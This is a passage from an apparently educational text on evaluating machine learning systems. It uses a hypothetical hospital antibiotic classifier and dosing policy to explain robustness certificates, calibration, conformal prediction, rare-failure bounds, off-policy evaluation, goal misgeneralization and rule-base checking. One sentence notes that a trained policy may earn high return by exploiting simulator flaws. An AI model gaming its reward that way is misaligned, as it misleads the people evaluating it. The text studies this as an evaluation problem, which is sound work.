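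R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the winning answer, p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The proof relies on the overlap between the noise distributions around the original and altered inputs. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, most of the noisy copies that were likely before are still likely afterwards. Whatever the network does, the winner's probability can fall from p_A to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), so the winner keeps its majority as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

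With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, for example, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. This radius limits the total change to an image, so it can't be compared directly with 8/255, which limits the change to each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If all of them may change at once, the certificate covers a change of only 0.64/√3,072 per value, or about 3/255.

The evaluator has to estimate p_A from a sample, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Stronger noise extends the radius but makes the image harder to recognise. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so users have to run the model many times for each input.

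### Proofs by bounding and branching

Other provers examine the network itself, without random sampling. They start with the range of allowed inputs and calculate the range of possible values at each layer. If every possible output satisfies the requirement, the proof is complete.

A tiny network shows the steps. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). Its output is y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, and y must stay above 0. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 on y, and the proof fails. But the two units can't both equal 1, because at least one is always 0.

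Branching fixes this by splitting the problem. If x is at least 0, then h₂ = 0 and y is at least 0.5. If x is at most 0, then h₁ = 0 and y is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds.

Linear bound propagation can avoid this split. It places a straight line above each hidden unit, here h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the prover adds the two lines, x cancels out and the sum is at most 1, so y is at least 0.5. In larger networks the lines are often too loose, and the prover has to split cases as well. The number of cases can double with every hidden unit it splits, so these proofs can take a long time.

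Researchers compare provers at VNN-COMP, an annual competition. Each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and tries to prove the property or find a counterexample. A correct result earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools are converging on linear bounds with branching, run on graphics processors. The winner that year, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found 1,082 counterexamples in the main track.

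α,β-CROWN also came first in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second, and PyRAT came third. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

The upper figure makes proofs seem to scale further than they do, because it is for VGGNet-16, an image classifier, and some of the properties for that network allow only a single pixel to change. The two CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and the two vision transformers have about 70,000 each. The transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their properties allow changes of just 1/255. The organisers' counts of solved problems are not estimates of worst-case accuracy, because the teams that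 propose problems often remove the easy ones.

Provers can also have bugs. In 2025, three tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample, one of them 55 times. Some counterexamples worked on one computer and failed on another because of rounding. The competition now includes problems with known answers, including a set with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof for a problem in that set must be wrong.

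The antibiotic classifier is easier to verify than an image model. If it is a small network with 40 numerical inputs, current tools have a good chance of proving or disproving robustness in most cases. The hard part for the hospital is choosing a perturbation set that matches what goes wrong on the ward.

### What a small norm ball leaves out

A norm ball limits only the size of a change, so it can include changes that alter the right answer. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fitted their original label. On such an image, the answer scored as correct may be less sensible than a different one. The study was small, but it suggests that a perfect score on this benchmark is the wrong target.

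The ball also excludes many harmless changes. Moving a striped image sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white, a change far larger than 8/255, although a person would hardly notice. Some VNN-COMP problems use more realistic sets, such as the images that a slight camera movement could produce, or a region around the paraphrases of a sentence. But the camera movements are tiny, in some cases a hundredth of a millimetre.

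Hospital records need yet another set of perturbations. The same patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, may be recorded as 1.0 in one unit or 88.4 in another. A small norm ball around the first value excludes the second. It also excludes an empty allergy field, a misplaced decimal point and a result from another patient. A proof about 5% errors in blood results doesn't cover these errors, but the hospital can test for their effects directly by adding them to real records.

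### Reliability: whether the scores mean anything

The classifier fails for 2.9% of patients, but a doctor needs to know which recommendations to doubt. This is possible if its scores are calibrated, meaning that recommendations with a score of 0.9 turn out to be suitable about 90% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. The evaluator groups cases by score, finds the gap between the average score and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

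ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |success rate_b − average score_b|

For the 1,000 patients, the calculation might look like this:

| Score group | Patients | Average score | Suitable recommendations | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 0.990 | 788 | 98.5% | 0.5 points |
| Middle | 150 | 0.950 | 141 | 94.0% | 1.0 point |
| Low | 50 | 0.800 | 42 | 84.0% | 4.0 points |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 4.0, or 0.75 percentage points. This is a good result, but the grouping can hide serious errors. Suppose 40 of the patients with high scores have kidney disease. Their average score is also 0.99, but the classifier is right for only 32 of them, or 80%. The grouping hides this because the classifier does slightly better on the other 760 patients in the group than their scores suggest. A low ECE also doesn't make the scores useful. If the classifier gave every recommendation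 a score of 0.971, its ECE on these patients would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help doctors find the 29 failures.

In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when its score is high enough and refers the other cases to a doctor. Evaluators report its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and the error rate among those cases. If our classifier answers only the high-scoring cases, its coverage is 80% and its error rate falls from 2.9% to 1.5% (12 in 800). All of this improvement is among patients with healthy kidneys, whose error rate falls from 2% to about 0.5%. For patients with kidney disease, the rate stays at 20%, with 8 errors among the 40 who still get an answer.

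### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. The guarantee does not require calibrated scores or even a good model.

Suppose the hospital has another 999 patients for whom the panel has chosen the best drug. For each patient, the evaluator calculates 1 minus the classifier's score for that drug, so a large value means the classifier gave the best drug a low score. The evaluator sorts the 999 values and takes the 900th smallest, say 0.93. For a new patient, the program returns every drug with a score of at least 1 − 0.93, or 0.07.

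The guarantee is that the set contains the best drug with a probability of at least 90%. It depends on exchangeability, which means that the 999 patients and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new patient's value is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and has at least a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 900. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest value, and

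P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

The probability is an average over patients and possible calibration samples. With a particular sample of 999, true coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%. Coverage may also differ between groups. If it is 92% for patients with healthy kidneys and 52% for the 5% with kidney disease, the overall figure is still 90%.

Calibrating separately for each group solves this if there are enough cases. With 50 kidney patients, the hospital can aim for 90% coverage by using the 46th smallest value. For 99% coverage it would need a 51st value, which it doesn't have, so the program would have to return all eight drugs for every kidney patient.

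Exchangeability fails if the classifier is used in another ward or an outbreak changes which patients arrive. Some versions reweight the calibration cases, but the hospital would need to know how the population had changed. Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only whether the set includes the best drug, and the same set may also include a drug that could kill the patient.

### Weighting by the operational profile

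Weighting the test's failure rates by each ward's mix of patients again gives 2.9% for the general ward and 12.8% for the kidney ward. The 95% margin is about 1 percentage point either side for the general ward but almost 7 for the kidney ward, because that estimate relies heavily on only 50 tested patients with kidney disease. The hospital should test more such patients before moving the classifier. This would make the test sample less like the general ward, but the weights correct for differences in the mix of known patient types. They don't correct for differences within a type. If patients on the kidney ward are sicker than the 50 in the test, or take other drugs, the 20% failure rate may not apply to them.

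### Failures too rare for testing

None of these estimates says much about a failure that never occurred in the test. Suppose a program completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest p for which this chance is still at least 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can claim a failure rate below about 0.3%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the number to about 4.7 million. A hospital that treats 20 eligible patients a day would need about 410 years to reach three million. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever developers retrain the model, since the new version could fail where the old one did not.

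Some industries need much lower failure rates. In civil aviation, the usual target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot establish such a low rate for software.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, address the question with Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a prior belief. If an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only even odds of surviving a thousand more. To conclude after any practical amount of testing that the failure rate is as low as one in a billion, the assessor would have to be almost convinced of it before the test began.

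Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider ways around the problem, such as building several versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million. But programmers may make the same mistakes, and an earlier experiment with 27 versions of one program had found far more joint failures than would be expected if failures were independent. To show that joint failures are that rare, the evaluator would have to test for as long as before.

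The best reply is that testing is seldom the only evidence. Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers later developed conservative Bayesian methods that combine a modest prior claim with failure-free operation. Suppose a proof or a thorough review justifies 90% confidence that a program has no faults at all. Let θ be this confidence. After n failure-free trials, the chance of failure on the next one is at most the largest value, over all p, of

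(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, the chance is about 0.04/n, so it falls to one in a million after about 40,000 trials. Without the prior evidence, an assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally plausible would need about a million trials.

This reply works for a short program that somebody could plausibly get entirely right. It doesn't help the antibiotic classifier, which has already failed 29 times, so the probability that it has no faults is zero. Prior evidence could still support a narrower claim, for example that the classifier never recommends a penicillin when the allergy field is filled in. A prover might establish this for all permitted inputs. The two papers' argument is therefore strongest against broad claims about a learned model's whole behaviour, for which neither proofs nor a credible prior exist.

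### Safety: from average error to hazards

Safety depends on which errors occur and what happens next. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a severe penicillin allergy. A classifier that gave a penicillin to all 20 and a suitable drug to everyone else would be 98% accurate. No hospital could use it, even though it would be more accurate than the hospital's classifier, which is 97.1% accurate.

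Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards. The hospital lists what could injure a patient, traces how a recommendation might contribute, and decides how often it can tolerate this. Safety methods for machine learning such as AMLAS then turn the results into requirements for the model. For the classifier, they might include:

| Hazard | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An allergic patient receives a penicillin | Penicillins recommended to at most 2% of severely allergic patients | Test on allergic patients only |
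| A drug damages the kidneys | Failure rate below 3% among patients with kidney disease | Larger sample of these patients |
| A patient with sepsis receives an ineffective drug | An ineffective drug counts as 50 ordinary errors; weighted total below 60 per 1,000 patients | Panel grades errors by severity |
| The laboratory feed fails and sends zeros | No recommendation based on the false values | Simulated failure of the feed |

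The classifier already fails the second requirement, with a rate of 20%. It also fails the last one by design, because it always picks the highest-scoring drug and cannot refuse.

Weighting errors by severity can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose an ordinary error has a weight of 1 and an ineffective drug for sepsis has a weight of 50. If 2 of the classifier's 29 errors involve ineffective drugs for sepsis and the other 27 are ordinary, its weighted total is 127. A rival with 40 ordinary errors has a total of 40, so it is less accurate but meets the third requirement.

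The 2% limit in the first row comes from a calculation. Suppose the hospital will tolerate one severe allergic reaction per 100,000 recommendations. It assumes that 2% of patients have the allergy, that doctors overlook a quarter of the dangerous recommendations, and that one in ten allergic patients who receive the drug reacts severely. If r is the share of allergic patients for whom the classifier recommends a penicillin, then

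0.02 × r × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1/100,000

and r is 2%. By the rule of three, the hospital can support this limit with 150 allergic patients and no failures. To test the original target directly, it would have to follow 300,000 patients without seeing a single reaction.

Dividing the problem this way makes a rare harm testable, but Butler and Finelli's warning about independence applies here too. Suppose the allergy field is empty for 5% of allergic patients, and the classifier recommends penicillins to 40% of patients with no recorded allergy. These cases alone bring r to 5% × 40%, or 2%, which is the whole allowance. The doctor meant to catch the error may be looking at the same empty field. If doctors overlook all of these recommendations instead of a quarter, the rate of severe reactions is four times the target. A test on 150 patients whose records list the allergy would include none of these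 cases, so the sample has to include patients whose allergy appears only in the notes.

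## Learning without labelled answers: clustering and reinforcement learning

The panel of specialists could test the antibiotic classifier because they could say which drugs suited each patient, and because one recommendation did not change the next record. Clustering and reinforcement learning each lack one of these advantages, so held-out testing in its usual form does not suit them. Clustering has no labelled answers to check the results against, and a policy learned by reinforcement affects which situations come next.

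### Clusters and anomalies

Internal indices score a clustering, or grouping of similar items, from the data alone. A common one, the silhouette, compares an item's average distance *a* from the rest of its own cluster with its average distance *b* from the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

On the silhouette measure, an item in a compact, isolated cluster scores near 1, and an item on the border between two clusters scores near 0. Analysts often choose the number of clusters that gives the highest average score.

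Indices can disagree because each assumes a particular kind of cluster. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) compares 26 of them on 16,177 new artificial datasets with known groups. In one example, the silhouette and the Dunn index both rank the true grouping first. If the algorithm had never produced that grouping, the silhouette's top-ranked grouping would have had a similarity to the truth of almost 0.9 out of 1, and the Dunn index's would have been below 0.6. Simpson and colleagues also accept that real data may have several reasonable groupings, and that the best one can depend on what it is used for.

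An analyst can also test a clustering's stability by clustering many random subsamples and checking whether the same items stay together. Researchers are still developing this approach in methods such as *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (2026). If the groups change from one subsample to another, they are probably an accident of the sample, though stable groups can still be useless.

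Suppose the hospital wants to group infected patients so that each group can start on a different antibiotic. It clusters 1,000 patients by their blood results and gets two groups, of 600 and 400. The average silhouette is 0.9, and 100 reruns on random halves of the data all give the same division. But the results come from two laboratories that report creatinine in different units, and the algorithm has separated the patients by laboratory. Cultures later find resistant bacteria in 120 of the 600 patients and 80 of the 400, or 20% of each group, so the grouping doesn't help in choosing an antibiotic.

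Comparing the clusters with outside labels reveals the problem, if the evaluator corrects for chance agreement. The Rand index is the share of patient pairs on which two groupings agree, either by putting both patients together or by separating them. The clusters and the culture results agree on 51% of pairs, which is what chance would produce, so the adjusted Rand index, which sets chance agreement to 0 and a perfect match to 1, is 0.

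The score also depends on which labels the clusters are compared with. The same clusters would score a perfect 1 against the laboratories' names, and a low score against known categories may mean that the algorithm has found a new subgroup. The most direct test is to use the clusters for their intended purpose. The hospital can fix the groups, assign new patients to them, and check whether choosing drugs by group gives more suitable prescriptions than giving everyone the same drug. This is another held-out test, but it evaluates the prescribing rule rather than the clusters.

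Anomaly detectors, which flag unusual items, are hard to test because nobody knows what they missed. Suppose a detector flags 100 of a hospital's 10,000 records as likely data errors, and clerks confirm 40. To estimate the share of errors it catches, the clerks must also check a random sample of the other 9,900 records. If they find 2 errors in 500, about 40 errors went unflagged and the detector catches roughly half. Because the sample contains so few errors, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 22% to 89%. The hospital could get a more precise figure by planting artificial errors, but the figure would apply only to the kinds of error it planted.

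### Why a policy needs more than a file of cases

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability π(a|s) of each action *a* in each state *s*. For a policy that sets a patient's antibiotic dose each morning, the state is the patient's latest record, the action is the dose, and the reward is 1 if the patient has recovered by the end of the course. The usual measure of a policy is its expected return:

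J(π) = E_π [Σ γᵗ rₜ]

Here rₜ is the reward on day *t*, and γ discounts later rewards. With one reward at the end and no discount, J is the probability of recovery.

The average runs over courses of treatment, and the probability of each course depends on the policy:

P(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …

A treatment policy's choices affect how patients respond, and those responses affect its next choices, so two policies used on the same ward can end up with different patient populations. The actions of agents built on language models likewise affect the situations they handle later.

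Comparing the policy's doses with the doctors' doesn't solve this problem. If the two have a 95% chance of agreeing each day, independently of other days, they agree throughout a 14-day course for only 49% of patients. For the rest, the records after the first disagreement describe the response to the doctors' treatment rather than the policy's. When the doses differ, the policy's may also have been the better one.

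### Judging one policy from another's records

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's expected return from data that another policy produced. The basic method is importance sampling. The evaluator gives extra weight to the recorded courses that the new policy would have made more likely. The patient's responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel out, and the weight is a product of ratios:

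w = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ)

where μ is the old policy, here the doctors' habits. The estimate is the average of *w* times the return.

Suppose a course lasts two days, and each day the doctors give a high dose with probability 0.2 and a standard dose with probability 0.8. The new policy swaps these probabilities. Each high dose multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each standard dose by 0.2/0.8, or ¼.

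| Doses in the records | Patients | Recovered | Weight of each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 4 | 3 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| One of each | 32 | 20 | 4 × ¼ = 1 |
| Standard, standard | 64 | 32 | ¼ × ¼ = 1/16 |

Under the doctors' decisions, 55% of patients recovered. For the new policy, the estimate is (3 × 16 + 20 × 1 + 32 × 1/16) / 100, or 70%. But this relies heavily on four patients. If one more of them had not recovered, the estimate would be 54%. A standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², gives an effective sample size of about nine for the 100 records.

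The problem worsens with each added day. Over 14 days, the largest possible weight is 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, and the hospital would need about 15 million records to get the equivalent of one effective record. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this the "curse of horizon", in which the estimator is unbiased but its variance may grow exponentially with the number of steps.

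Common refinements of importance sampling don't reliably remove the curse of horizon. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions that came before it. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which lowers variance but adds some bias. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the amount of data either method needs can still grow as 2 to the power of the number of steps. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that the per-decision version doesn't always have lower variance than basic importance sampling, but they give conditions under which it does.

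The calculation also requires that the doctors sometimes took each action the new policy might take, and that the records contain whatever guided their choices. If doctors gave high doses to patients who looked sicker, but nobody recorded how sick they looked, the estimate will make high doses seem worse than they are.

### Reliable training and reliable behaviour

Retraining the same algorithm with a different random seed (the number that starts its random choices) may produce a much worse policy. A single trained policy may also do well on one occasion and badly on the next. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed separate metrics for these two kinds of unreliability and for instability during training.

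| Source of variation | Dispersion | Tail risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time within a training run | Spread of changes between successive scores | Worst sudden drops; worst falls from an earlier peak |
| Different training runs | Spread of scores between runs | Average score of the worst runs |
| Repeated use of one trained policy | Spread of scores between uses | Average score of the worst uses |

They measure dispersion by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For tail risk they use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst share α of results:

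CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ the α-quantile of X]

Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times each on several simulated robot tasks. SAC and TD3 roughly tied for the best median performance, but SAC was more reliable on every metric during training. Both were relatively unreliable after training. A hospital that installs one policy and doesn't retrain it needs the metrics for consistency over repeated use, while a developer who retrains every month also needs the metrics for consistency across training runs.

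Few researchers did enough runs to measure any of this well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games on which most papers had reported three or five runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times each and found that a firm comparison of median scores across games could require 50 to 100 runs. Some papers had also reported an algorithm's best score during training instead of its final one, which was enough to reverse a ranking. On Procgen, another set of games, several algorithms presented as improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game.

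Agarwal and colleagues recommended bootstrap confidence intervals, which are calculated by resampling the runs many times, and the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. The interquartile mean is good for comparing algorithms when there are few runs, but it is a poor guide to safety, since a policy could fail disastrously in a fifth of runs without affecting the mean.

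Advice is now stricter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dismisses a result from one seed as "an anecdote" and recommends bootstrap intervals, with a correction when researchers make many comparisons. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning as a late stage of model training, calculates how many seeds a claim needs. The usual formula for *n* runs of each method is

n = 2(z_{α/2} + z_β)² σ² / Δ²

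where σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the true difference, and the two *z* values set the risks of a false alarm and a missed effect. With σ at 5 percentage points, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, a 5-point gain needs 16 runs of each method and a 2-point gain needs 99. Almost nobody runs that many, according to the same text.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of random seeds affects the uncertainty of scores in *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated tasks with safety limits. The 95% margin of error on a final score averaged about 90% of the score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and narrowed slowly after that. They chose to use ten. Five seeds may therefore reveal a large difference between methods, but not a gain of a few per cent. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar scores,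 which made the three-seed margin misleadingly narrow.

Chan and colleagues' metrics are still in use. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to repeated runs of a fixed policy, and *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the metrics with measures specific to epidemic control.

### Changed dynamics and noisy observations

A policy can fail because the world responds differently than expected or because the readings it receives are wrong. Both kinds of error can build up over time. Suppose a policy gives 100 mg of a drug every morning, and patients clear half of what is in the body each day. The amount after each dose levels off at 200 mg. In a patient with kidney disease who clears only 20% a day, it goes from 100 to 180, 244, 295 and 336 mg, and eventually approaches 500. If anything above 300 mg is toxic, the policy looks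 safe for the first four days. An evaluator has to simulate whole courses of treatment at several clearance rates and record the highest amount in each.

A policy that measures the amount of drug each morning and tops it up to 200 mg would cope with slow clearance, but it depends on an accurate measurement. If the measurement is 20% too low, the amount in the same patient settles at about 238 mg. To test the effect of such errors, the evaluator corrupts only the reading that the policy receives, while the simulated patient continues from the true value. An opponent can also steer a policy into states it handles badly, as attacks on Go programs have shown.

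### Goal misgeneralization

Some policies stay competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the far left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. The level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

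Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, each with a coin at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training "get the coin" and "go right" had called for the same behaviour.

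Two further tests helped to identify what the agent had learned. The training method uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, although the critic's estimates were highest for positions just before it. "Go right" therefore describes the agent's behaviour better than "go to the wall".

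The average score alone could hide the problem by suggesting partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since many coins lie on the way to the end of the level.

More varied training can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

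Neither figure is a safe rule for other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of levels that separated the intended goal from a substitute. In two of the games, standard training failed until this share reached about 10%. This is partly because the substitute loses so little return when few levels separate the goals. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of levels separate them, an agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average, which training may not correct. Methods that select the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return were more successful. But in one game, a method that estimated this shortfall poorly did worse than standard training.

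An evaluator must therefore guess which substitute goals fit the training data and build test cases that distinguish them from the intended goal. For example, the dosing policy might have learned to lower a patient's temperature, because in training this always accompanied recovery. The hospital could test it on simulated patients who take paracetamol, which lowers a fever without curing the infection. If the policy cuts the antibiotic as soon as the fever drops, it has learned the wrong goal.

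### Constraint cost and rare catastrophes

A single reward can mix benefit and harm, so safety researchers often track harm separately, as a cost. A constrained problem asks for the policy with the highest expected return whose expected cost C(π) stays within a limit *d*:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Tomilin and colleagues show why it matters to separate reward from cost. In one episode of a navigation task, an agent trained without regard to cost reached 33 goals by driving straight through hazards. An agent trained with a limit on cost went around most of the hazards and still reached 31 goals, so their returns would hardly distinguish the two.

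A policy can also meet its limit at the end of training after breaking it many times along the way. Tomilin and colleagues measure this by cumulative violation, the average excess over the limit during training as a fraction of the limit:

V = [1 / (d(T₁ − T₀))] ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

where T₀ and T₁ mark the start and end of training. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to walk without exceeding a speed limit, three of the four methods compared broke the cost limit during training, and all four met it at the end. One exceeded it by more than 100% on average. These violations harm nobody in a simulator, but they would matter greatly if the hospital let a policy learn on patients. A hazard analysis, for which researchers have adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning, has to cover training as well as use.

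Even after training, a policy's average cost can hide rare disasters. If the limit on average cost is 25, a policy with no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 2,000 in the hundredth meets the limit, because its average is 20. Expected return can also hide them. Suppose policy A returns 100 in 99% of episodes and −500 in the other 1%, while policy B always returns 90. A has the higher average return, 94, but the average of its worst 5% of episodes is (0.01 × −500 + 0.04 × 100) / 0.05, or −20, compared with 90 for B.

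Evaluators can detect this with CVaR only if the test includes the rare event. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each final policy on 128 episodes. A test of that size has a 28% chance of missing an event that occurs in 1% of episodes. Evaluators need to run many more episodes, or start some in dangerous states and weight the results by how often those states arise. A safety shield, which blocks forbidden actions, can prevent some disasters directly.

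### Simulators and the gap to reality

Simulators make much of this testing practical. CRAX runs up to about a million steps per second on one graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues completed their full set of experiments in two weeks. They estimate that an older, widely used benchmark would have taken close to a year. An evaluator can also give the same simulated patient two different treatments or observe the effects of a dangerous overdose, neither of which is possible on a ward.

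Running more simulated episodes reduces only random error. If the simulator leaves out a drug interaction, simulating a million patients will give a precise but inaccurate estimate of the failure rate. Training can make this error worse, because a policy may achieve a high return by exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

Sensors are another part of the gap. Most of the CRAX experiments give the agent precise numerical readings of its own state and surroundings. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced these with camera images, which are closer to what many real robots receive, every method they tested earned less reward. On five of the eight tasks, none learned a meaningful policy. The images were simulated, so this experiment doesn't measure the whole gap.

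The hospital can check its simulator by running the doctors' dosing habits in it and comparing the simulated recoveries with the recorded ones. A mismatch would reveal a fault, but a match would support the simulator only for the patient states that the doctors' doses tend to produce, and the new policy may lead to different states. The hospital could then introduce the policy in stages, with a doctor approving each dose, and compare each patient's response with the simulator's prediction before allowing doses that differ more from usual practice.

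## Symbolic AI: checking the rules, the reasoning and the knowledge

The hospital can find some faults in its rule base without a simulator or patient records, because specialists wrote down the rules and a program can check whether they are consistent with one another. The evaluator must also find out whether the inference engine, the program that applies the rules, reasons correctly, and whether the rules are true and cover the patients who arrive. These questions need separate evidence, since a correct engine can derive a bad recommendation from a false rule.

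### Faults in a small rule base

Suppose an early draft of the hospital's program contains these six rules. Piperacillin is a penicillin.

1. If the patient has sepsis, the infection is severe.
2. If the infection is severe, give piperacillin.
3. If the patient has sepsis, give piperacillin.
4. If the infection is severe and the patient has a fever, give piperacillin.
5. If the patient is allergic to penicillin, do not give piperacillin.
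6. If the infection is severe and blood pressure is low, the patient has sepsis.

*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) defined most of the faults in the table below. It came out of work on ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on chemotherapy. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) restated these faults in formal logic and also covered circularity.

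| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Two rules apply to the same patient and reach incompatible conclusions | Rules 2 and 5, for an allergic patient with a severe infection |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would change no final conclusion | Rule 3, because rules 1 and 2 already lead from sepsis to piperacillin |
| Subsumption | A rule repeats another's conclusion under narrower conditions | Rule 4, which adds a fever to rule 2 |
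| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to where it began | Rules 1 and 6 |
| Missing case | The rules reach no final conclusion for a possible patient | A patient with a mild bladder infection |

Suwa and colleagues treat conflict as a definite error, but the other faults may be harmless. The loop between rules 1 and 6 causes no trouble if the engine detects loops and staff can enter either fact directly. Rule 3 does no damage until someone edits rule 2 to recommend a newer drug and forgets rule 3, which would still recommend piperacillin for sepsis. Redundancy is worse in a system like MYCIN, where rules add weight to a conclusion, because two copies of a rule count the same evidence twice. Preece and colleagues describe such faults as symptoms. Rule 4 may be a leftover, or a specialist may have left a condition out of rule 2.

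Repairing one fault can also create another. If the hospital adds "and has no penicillin allergy" to rules 2, 3 and 4, the conflict disappears, but an allergic patient with sepsis now gets no recommendation.

The ONCOCIN checker listed every combination of the conditions used by a group of rules. One group, which set the dose of a single drug, had three conditions with two values each, giving eight combinations. The checker found a conflicting pair of rules, a redundant pair and two combinations that no rule covered. It correctly did not flag two other rules that gave different doses for the same patients, because one was a default that the engine tried only after the ordinary rules had failed. During development, the checker found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of conditions, so an expert still had to review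 its output.

The early checkers compared rules in pairs. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes Lockheed's CHECK program, which also searched for circular rules and dead ends. CHECK would still have missed rule 3, which is redundant because of a chain of two other rules. KB-Reducer, which AT&T built in 1987, traced each conclusion back to the smallest sets of input facts that could produce it. This exposed conflict and redundancy along chains, but the method failed on any rule base that contained a loop.

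### Checking rules with a solver

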